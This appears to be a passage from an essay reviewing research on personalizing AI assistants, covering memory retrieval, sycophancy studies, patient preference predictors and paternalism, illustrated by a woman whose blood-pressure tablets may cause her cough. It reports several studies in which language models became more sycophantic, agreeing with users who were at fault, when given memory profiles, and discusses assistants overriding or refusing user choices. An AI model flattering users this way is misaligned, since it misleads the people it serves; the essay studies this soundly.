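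Memory systems often search for notes that resemble the question, assuming those will be the useful ones. In this test, searching by similar wording and by similar meaning both did worse than the large models. The cough example shows why, because a question about antihistamines would bring up the woman's remarks on pollen and loratadine, while the note about her blood pressure, the one fact that matters, would rank so low that the system might never use it.

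The annotators' judgements are not a perfect standard either. Someone without medical training would probably mark "takes ramipril" as irrelevant to a question about antihistamines, and a model trained to agree with them would learn to ignore it. Most of the extra details the models chose were probably irrelevant, like the user's creativity. But at least for medical questions, the people judging relevance need to know more than the user does.

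In the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant and asked for a personalized reply. Annotators judged 54.6% of these replies no better than a generic one. On average, replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better than generic ones, while those from two open-weight models were slightly worse. This is consistent with PRISM-X, where a prompted model came last, although Zhang's models were much newer.

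However, the annotators were not the users. They could judge whether a reply that avoided sedating antihistamines read well, but not how much it would help someone who dreads drowsiness. Language models were no substitute for the users either, as they rated the personalized replies more highly than the annotators did. Several open-weight models rated replies higher for including phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

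### Tailoring an answer can make it worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Reasoning*, tested assistants that started with no information about the user and had to ask for it. They turned ten standard tests, from competition mathematics to social common sense, into conversations with simulated users. Each user had hidden preferences about the answer, such as how much jargon to use or how much reassurance to give, and answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing else. The models could take up to five turns before answering.

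The researchers scored how well each answer fitted the user's preferences, then put the result on a common scale:

score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of a generic answer) / (fit when told everything − fit of a generic answer)

A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as being told all the preferences at the start, and a negative score means that the model would have done better giving everyone the same answer. Of the 210 scores (21 models on ten tests), 61, or 29%, were negative. Scores varied a good deal even between related models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored above zero on all ten tests, while o3 scored below zero on five and fell to −50.4 on one logic test.

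The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to fit the user's preferences better. Forcing models to ask more helped on social reasoning but worsened the fit on mathematics and science.

Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of questions correctly when they ignored the user's preferences, 61.8% when they received the full list, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics but improved on one test of common sense. Li and colleagues think that training on mathematics may lead models to rely on a few well-practised ways of solving a problem, which don't work when a user needs a different one, such as a solution without calculus.

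The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may lose less accuracy. Every question also had the same correct answer for everyone, and the preferences concerned only how to explain it. The test could therefore show personalization making an answer less accurate, but it could hardly show personalization making one more accurate. That leaves out the main thing that knowledge of a user can add, as when knowing that someone takes ramipril changes the right advice.

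### What researchers noticed and simulated judges missed

Scientists' searches for papers they haven't read are a good test of selection, because the results must be both new to them and relevant to their work. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a research assistant built for this purpose. It infers a profile of the user from papers they have chosen, suggests ways to tailor a report to their question, then writes the report from the scientific literature. The user can edit the profile and choose among the suggestions.

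In the first tests, which used simulated users, a language model judge preferred the system's personalized suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial with five real users, people liked roughly 60% of each kind, though all five preferred a personalized report to a generic one.

Balepur and colleagues then watched 21 computer science researchers use the system for 90 minutes each. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile entries, suggestions and parts of reports they judged. Their complaints about the rest included nine common errors that none of the original automatic measures had caught.

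Four of these errors were in the profiles. The system used technical terms from outside the user's field, assumed that something true of one paper was true of all the user's work, and presented a convention of the field as a personal habit. It also drew false contrasts, telling users they were one thing and not another when they were the other. Some reports were too vague, had the wrong format or ignored part of an instruction.

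The remaining errors were in the suggestions, which strayed from the question or, more often, were too narrow. Narrowness accounted for 44% of the complaints about suggestions, and it is directly relevant to the information gap. If someone has always studied a problem with surveys, a report restricted to surveys will closely match their profile but leave out the experiment that would answer their question.

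Balepur and colleagues tested whether simulated judges could find these errors when told what to look for. They gave four language models a definition of each error, some examples and the same material the user had seen, and asked them to predict whether the user had been satisfied. None of the four did significantly better than a judge that always predicted satisfaction, which would be right two thirds of the time because there were two satisfactory items for every unsatisfactory one. Yet of 31 papers on personalization at a major language-technology conference in 2025, only two had tested their systems with the intended users.

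Participants valued control most. They liked describing themselves once instead of with every question, and found it easier to choose from a list of suggestions than to answer follow-up questions. Several wanted even more control, and one wanted to decide when the system should offer suggestions. Participants also liked highlights showing where the report had followed each suggestion. But when nothing was highlighted, some concluded that no relevant research existed, when the system might have missed it. As with the relationship advice, participants made these judgements on the spot, before they could know whether the reports had improved their research.

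### Profiles and agreement

The clearest evidence of a tilt toward sycophancy comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025). They collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong.

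Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations in its input, and with a memory profile built from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
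| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The conflicts had happened to strangers, so nothing in a student's profile could show who was at fault. Yet three of the five models became much more agreeable when they received a profile. In the two models that the researchers checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents.

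Accurate knowledge did matter for politics. Two of the models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

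*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a smaller but more consistent effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question made all 14 models tested more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was under 4 points if a conversation about science and technology came in between, and under 2 points if that conversation already reflected the user's persona. The study proposes summarizing profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for correction. Leaving out the profile would be a mistake in the woman's case, because it mentions the tablets as well as her theory about pollen.

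The way a memory system takes notes can make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems on invented conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Models that relied on memory were up to 40% more sycophantic than models that had the conversation itself in their input. This seems to be mainly because the systems saved snippets of what the user had said and discarded the context that corrected it. An assistant might tell the woman on Monday that her tablets could be the cause, and by Friday have only a note saying that she suffers from hay fever. In the same study, three simple changes to a memory system greatly reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

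### Warmth without giving way

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured emotional and factual accommodation separately, because an assistant can be gentle with someone and still disagree with them. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, and another model compared the answers in pairs. If the description made no difference, the personalized answer would show more of any given trait in about half of the pairs.

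When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating than the generic one in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%, so personalized answers usually challenged that view more than generic ones did. When users asked whether they were to blame for a conflict, the personalized answers were again more validating and more hedged, but they assigned responsibility in much the same way as the generic ones.

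In debates, where the model spoke as the user's equal, it gave way more readily. After a user said they strongly disagreed, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 73% of pairs. In longer debates of ten rounds, one model abandoned its position more often when users drew on their supposed personal experience or argued for something they wanted now at the expense of their long-term goal. A description of the user alone did not have this effect.

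The result for personal advice suggests that an assistant can use a profile and stay independent, but Kelley and Riedl assigned the descriptions at random, so a user's traits had no real connection with their problem. A model could challenge the user's view by blaming the problem on an irrelevant trait. For example, telling the woman that she coughs because she is an anxious person would count as challenging her theory about pollen, but it would be no more useful than agreeing with her.

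The finding on blame also seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' results, since both studies used Reddit conflicts in which the writer was at fault. The studies differed in their models, measures and instructions. Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description, whereas Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with a prompt to personalize. If that prompt caused much of the agreement, developers could make models less agreeable by rewording a few sentences. Jain is optimistic about separating personalization from sycophancy, and Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, quotes him as saying that the boundary between them "is not a fine line".

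### Highlighting for the machine

Personalization can also change what users do. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, asked 46 people to read two opposing articles on a subject such as vaping and then write an essay with help from GPT-4.1. The model based its suggestions on the full articles for half of them, and only on highlighted passages for the others, who knew before they started reading that it would use what they highlighted.

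The group with personalized suggestions highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group, and spent about three minutes longer reading. But they don't seem to have been more deeply engaged, because they made about a third as many edits, and unchanged AI text made up 92% of their essays, compared with 71% in the other group. They also felt a weaker sense of authorship and control over their essays, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Qin and colleagues conclude that people had stopped highlighting to understand the articles and started highlighting to feed the AI.

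This form of personalization was unusually restrictive, so its results may not apply to an assistant that adds a few facts about the user to everything else it knows. A model limited to the passages a writer has marked cannot point out a paragraph they skipped, which might contain the best argument against their essay. The model had more information than an imitation of the writer would, but it could still use only what the writer had chosen to mark.

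### Changing one fact at a time

Jain and colleagues suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without the user's context. But a difference between the two answers is not necessarily a fault, because taking ramipril ought to change the advice about a cough. Changing one item in the profile and comparing the answers would be more informative. The warning about the woman's tablets should stay if her profile gave dust instead of pollen as the cause, but disappear if it no longer listed ramipril.

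A developer could run this check on thousands of invented profiles without knowing what any user prefers. However, someone with medical knowledge must say which items should matter, and the check works only if the profile separates circumstances from opinions. Many notes don't make this distinction. "Has hay fever" could be a diagnosis from the woman's doctor or her own guess from last spring, and the assistant needs that information to decide how much weight to give the note.

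## When the user's own words should decide

An adviser can tell the woman with the cough about her tablets and leave the decision to her. If she were in a coma, someone else would have to decide, and a good prediction of what she would have said might be the best guide they had. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades and provides some of the best arguments for imitation.

### Two standards for patients who cannot speak

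Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. The best-interests standard means choosing what best serves the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, describes both as essential for surrogates, the relatives or friends who decide on a patient's behalf.

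*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes how surrogates usually decide for a patient. If the patient wrote an advance directive, which records the treatments they would want, surrogates follow it. Otherwise they use substituted judgment, choosing what they think the patient would have chosen. When they know little about the patient's preferences, they choose what they think is in the patient's best interests. At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

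This order means that a patient's choice can count for more than their health. Suppose a retired singer would have refused throat surgery that offered her five more years, because it would destroy her voice. A surrogate who agrees to the surgery wrongs her, even though it lengthens her life.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had the capacity to decide, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. An imitation model can help only with the factual question, and even there it may answer a slightly different one. A man might have emailed his brother that he never wanted to go on a ventilator, because he thought nobody ever came off one. He now has pneumonia and probably needs a ventilator for four days. A faithful model of his emails would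 predict that he would refuse it. But if he could decide today, a doctor would first explain that the ventilator was temporary, and he might well agree. Substituted judgment therefore requires something close to an informed preference, and here too pure imitation can leave out information the patient would have had when deciding.

Surrogates could abuse this reasoning, since anyone who dislikes a refusal can claim that the patient misunderstood something. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion usually knows that she could die without it, so a surrogate who set aside her religious beliefs would be overruling an informed decision.

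### How well do families predict?

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

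Raw percentages can also overstate what surrogates know about the particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test in which 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. They agreed 96% of the time about a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates gave the same answer equally often, so pairs matched at random would have agreed 95.1% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

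κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the clot-dissolving drug, kappa was (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The surrogates knew that almost everyone wanted the drug, but had very little idea who didn't. In another scenario, kappa was −0.02.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. With better data, a *patient preference predictor* of this kind could also use a patient's age, sex or religion. Critics objected that deciding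 patients' treatment by what similar people want would fail to respect them, even if the predictions were accurate.

### A model trained on the patient's own writing

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes to meet this objection by fine-tuning a language model on material about the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. In its example, a 26-year-old woman has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on similar people might show that most young women would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might indicate that she would want it to continue.

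The model would also estimate how sure she was and how much she would want her family involved. Developers could train the model on her medical records more often than on her shopping history, to give the records more influence. Ideally, she would have agreed to all this in advance and chosen which of her writings the model could use.

Some critics think a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't appreciate the reasons behind the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative can correctly report what a patient wanted without understanding why, and nobody thinks this disrespects the patient. The reply is fair for a relative who repeats what the patient said last month. But when a model infers the patient's preferences from emails on other subjects, the accuracy of that inference needs testing.

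Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they responded to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026). They pointed to a similar system that used different machine-learning methods and was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as human surrogates. Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, had helped build that system.

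Other tests had mixed results. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' treatment choices with about 70% accuracy after seeing a sample of their other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models barely improved when given 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney. Small neural networks trained on the same examples were 76% to 82% accurate, so the language models failed to use examples that contained enough information.

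In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train a prototype agent to represent them in planning their future care. They reported 86.7% agreement with the agent. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and these people, unlike an unconscious patient, could tell the researchers where the agent was wrong.

Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted. Even a perfect model of what someone wrote last year could therefore be wrong about what they would want now, as could a relative or an advance directive.

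### Does the model add anything to the emails?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient's files show what they would want, because the family can read the evidence themselves. If the files don't show this, the model falls back on patterns from its general training while still sounding like the patient. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if its answer were right, it would depend on what similar people want, which was the original complaint about patient preference predictors.

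Fine-tuning also discards the context of a remark, such as its date, its recipient and whether it was a joke. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, to find the patient's own statements for and against a treatment. It would show them word for word with their dates and sources, and the family and doctors would decide how much each one mattered.

This is a powerful objection, but it treats evidence as either present or absent, and evidence often comes in small amounts. Suppose a patient's emails contain ten remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse treatment as from someone who would accept it. If refusal and acceptance were equally likely beforehand and the remarks are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, which makes the chance of refusal 93%. A relative reading them would probably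 find no single remark decisive, while a good model might combine them correctly. However, ten remarks from the same bad week are not independent, and no one has shown that a model trained on someone's emails can reliably combine such weak evidence.

Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could give reasons for its prediction. It might cite a 1990 email in which the patient, sad that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. But someone would have to check that the email existed, and a family that had it would hardly need the prediction. For now, giving the family dated quotations from the patient seems safer.

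Some surrogates don't want a prediction. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, and the other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Funer and Hempeler (2026) see some potential in predictors but want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care in advance. With such tools, the person can still learn what a ventilator does before deciding whether to refuse one.

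### Voting and signing

A conscious person's words can also deserve priority over a better-informed substitute. Suppose a witness tells the police that a car was blue, but a camera shows that it was green. An assistant helping to write the statement should put "blue", because the court needs to know what the witness remembers. Changing it to "green" would make the statement useless as evidence of the witness's memory.

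A letter or essay under someone's own name has a similar purpose, since its readers want to know what that person thinks. Gwern considers it a betrayal of readers to publish a chatbot's prose under one's own name. If the woman asks for a draft to her sister, a ghostwriter that silently replaces the pollen with her tablets attributes to her a belief she doesn't hold. It should leave the pollen in the letter and tell her about the tablets in a separate note, so that the letter remains hers.

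Gwern also wants personal models to take part in politics for their users. They could follow far more public decisions than anyone has time for, and ask the user only when they were unsure. But a group can get the result it wants even when the models represent many of its members badly. Suppose 1,000 people would vote 520 to 480 in favour of a new swimming pool, and their models each have a 20% chance of voting the wrong way. The pool would still be expected to win, by 512 to 488, but about 200 people would have their votes cast against their wishes. This would still pass Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues' test of an equivalent outcome. Errors that all lean one way can change the outcome too. If the models' only errors were to vote against the pool for one in ten of its supporters, it would lose by 532 to 468.

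Voters can also be mistaken. Someone who wants to save the old pool might plan to vote yes without realizing that a yes vote closes it. Their model should tell them, then vote as they instruct. If it voted no without asking, it would probably give them the result they wanted, but it would take away their right to decide. Voters are also entitled to be wrong about economics, where it is much harder to tell a missing fact from a political disagreement.

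### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks someone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, an adult in a normal state of mind should receive a warning and then be free to cross. Only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

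Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Telling the woman that her tablets can cause a cough barely qualifies, because she can still buy the antihistamine, cetirizine. A delegate that refused to order it and booked a doctor's appointment instead would be acting like the person who seizes the man at the bridge. Mill allows this only when the danger is certain and there is no time for a warning. In the invented cough example, there is only a 30% chance that the tablets are causing the cough, and there is time to warn her because another day of coughing will do her little harm.

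Telling the user a fact she is missing is therefore the least paternalistic way to depart from imitating her. It serves an aim she already has and leaves the decision to her, whereas changing her order or refusing to help would override her decision.

Information can still become pressure. An assistant could wear her down by repeating the warning every morning until she rang the surgery, or manipulate her by mentioning only the most frightening cases. Mill's warning is a single accurate statement about the bridge, and an assistant's warning should be much the same.

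### A gambler, a believer and someone who would rather not know

A man who bets on football asks his assistant to find him better odds. Suppose he stakes £200 a week on bets he has an even chance of winning. If a winning bet returns £1.91 for each pound staked, he loses an average of £9 a week. If it returns £1.95, he loses £5. The better odds therefore save him £4 a week if he keeps staking £200, but if they encourage him to stake £400, he loses £10.

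He may not have added it up, so the assistant can tell him that £9 a week comes to about £470 a year. If he already knows this and still wants the odds, refusing him would be paternalistic, since he isn't missing a fact that would justify it. Mill makes an exception for people who are too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. Compulsive gamblers may sometimes fit that description, but an assistant cannot diagnose compulsive gambling from one question about odds.

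The man's own earlier instructions provide a better reason to refuse. If he wrote in January that he wanted to stop and asked the assistant to hold him to it, the assistant follows his wishes when it declines to look up odds in March. Self-exclusion schemes work similarly. Gamblers sign up in a calm moment, and bookmakers then refuse their bets for a set period. A model trained to imitate all the man's messages would look up the odds, because those messages include only one January email about stopping but dozens of weekends of betting.

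Suppose a woman has written devout emails for twenty years and began to doubt her faith two months ago. A model trained on all her writing will probably encourage her to keep believing, because most of that writing is devout. A model that gives more weight to recent messages may hurry her into leaving her faith. She may have read both the theologians and their critics, so she might not be missing any facts that a model could supply. A model of her past self can steer her even though everything it writes sounds like her.

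An assistant could help by showing her what she wrote and when, as Marchegiani's search tool would for a patient. It could also help her prepare for a prayer group one week and write a difficult letter to her priest the next. These requests don't conflict if she hasn't made up her mind.

If the woman with the cough had told her assistant never to mention side effects because reading about them makes her anxious, telling her about the tablets would be paternalistic, since it would override her explicit request in order to help her. But she would have made that request without knowing that a side effect might explain two months of coughing, and she cannot say whether the request covers this case without learning something about it. The assistant could ask whether she wants to hear about a possible link between her medicines and the cough. The question reveals part of the answer, but she can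 still decline to hear the rest.

The weight such a request deserves depends on what the person could do with the information. Someone who has declined a test for an incurable inherited disease may have good reason, since the result could bring years of dread and no treatment. An assistant that works out the likely result from their family's medical records should normally not reveal it. But if the woman were about to take a drug that is dangerous with her tablets, the assistant should warn her, whatever she had asked. Her situation would be close to that of Mill's man already stepping onto the bridge, and warning her is much milder than seizing him.

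### Who decides what counts as help?

Gwern would leave this to the user. The Guardian Angels rule against guiding the user, which Gwern calls "mental sovereignty", also keeps out the aims of the company that built the model. Gwern also thinks the model should be able to be as rude or heretical as its user. This protects people whose opinions a company might find embarrassing. But Gwern wants the model to help users develop their ideals and personality too, and it cannot do that without some view of what counts as development. Even its choice of questions directs the user's attention to some possibilities over others. A more realistic rule would let the model steer users only towards aims they have approved, and require it to be open about doing so. Under that rule, the gambler would still get no help unless he had thought to ask for it in January.

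Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode that would let users ask for support. For example, a user might keep seeking reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy is reasonable once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Training could instead reward replies that help the user live with uncertainty. In this mode, the assistant would also check for patterns such as growing distress or lost sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, describe the pattern or offer a different mode before suggesting outside help. Providers would have to disclose what each mode is trained to achieve.

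Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously. They answer that users can choose the mode and overrule it, but accept that defaults and labels would still influence people. The bigger problem may be that the people who would benefit most never turn the mode on. The woman with the cough only wants to know which antihistamine to buy, so she has no reason to choose a coach. The ordinary service therefore has to include a warning about her tablets.

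Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, ask who should set the limits on personalization. They note that general models typically learn from the feedback of fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few developers, so an unpersonalized model is hardly neutral. Personalization could give users more control over a model's values, but it could also reinforce their biases and divide society into groups that share few facts. They recommend a hierarchy of limits based on risk, with freedom to personalize within them. These limits help prevent serious harms, but they would do little for the woman, because an assistant that recommends cetirizine and forgets her tablets breaks no obvious rule.

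The companies that train assistants make most of these decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has treated faithfulness to human intent as its foundation since October 2026. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits, and a person's instructions are usually the best evidence of what they value. The word "usually" allows for a warning about the tablets. But a model can also omit the warning because it is focused on following instructions. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that earlier models often left a false claim uncorrected when it appeared in a routine task.

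Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude addresses the woman's case more directly. It asks Claude to volunteer information a user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this, and to care about the user's long-term well-being. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. This is close to Mill's position, but it relies on Claude to judge what each user would want to know. Users cannot easily check that judgement, because they don't know which warnings Claude left out. Independent testers could check some of it with invented user profiles.
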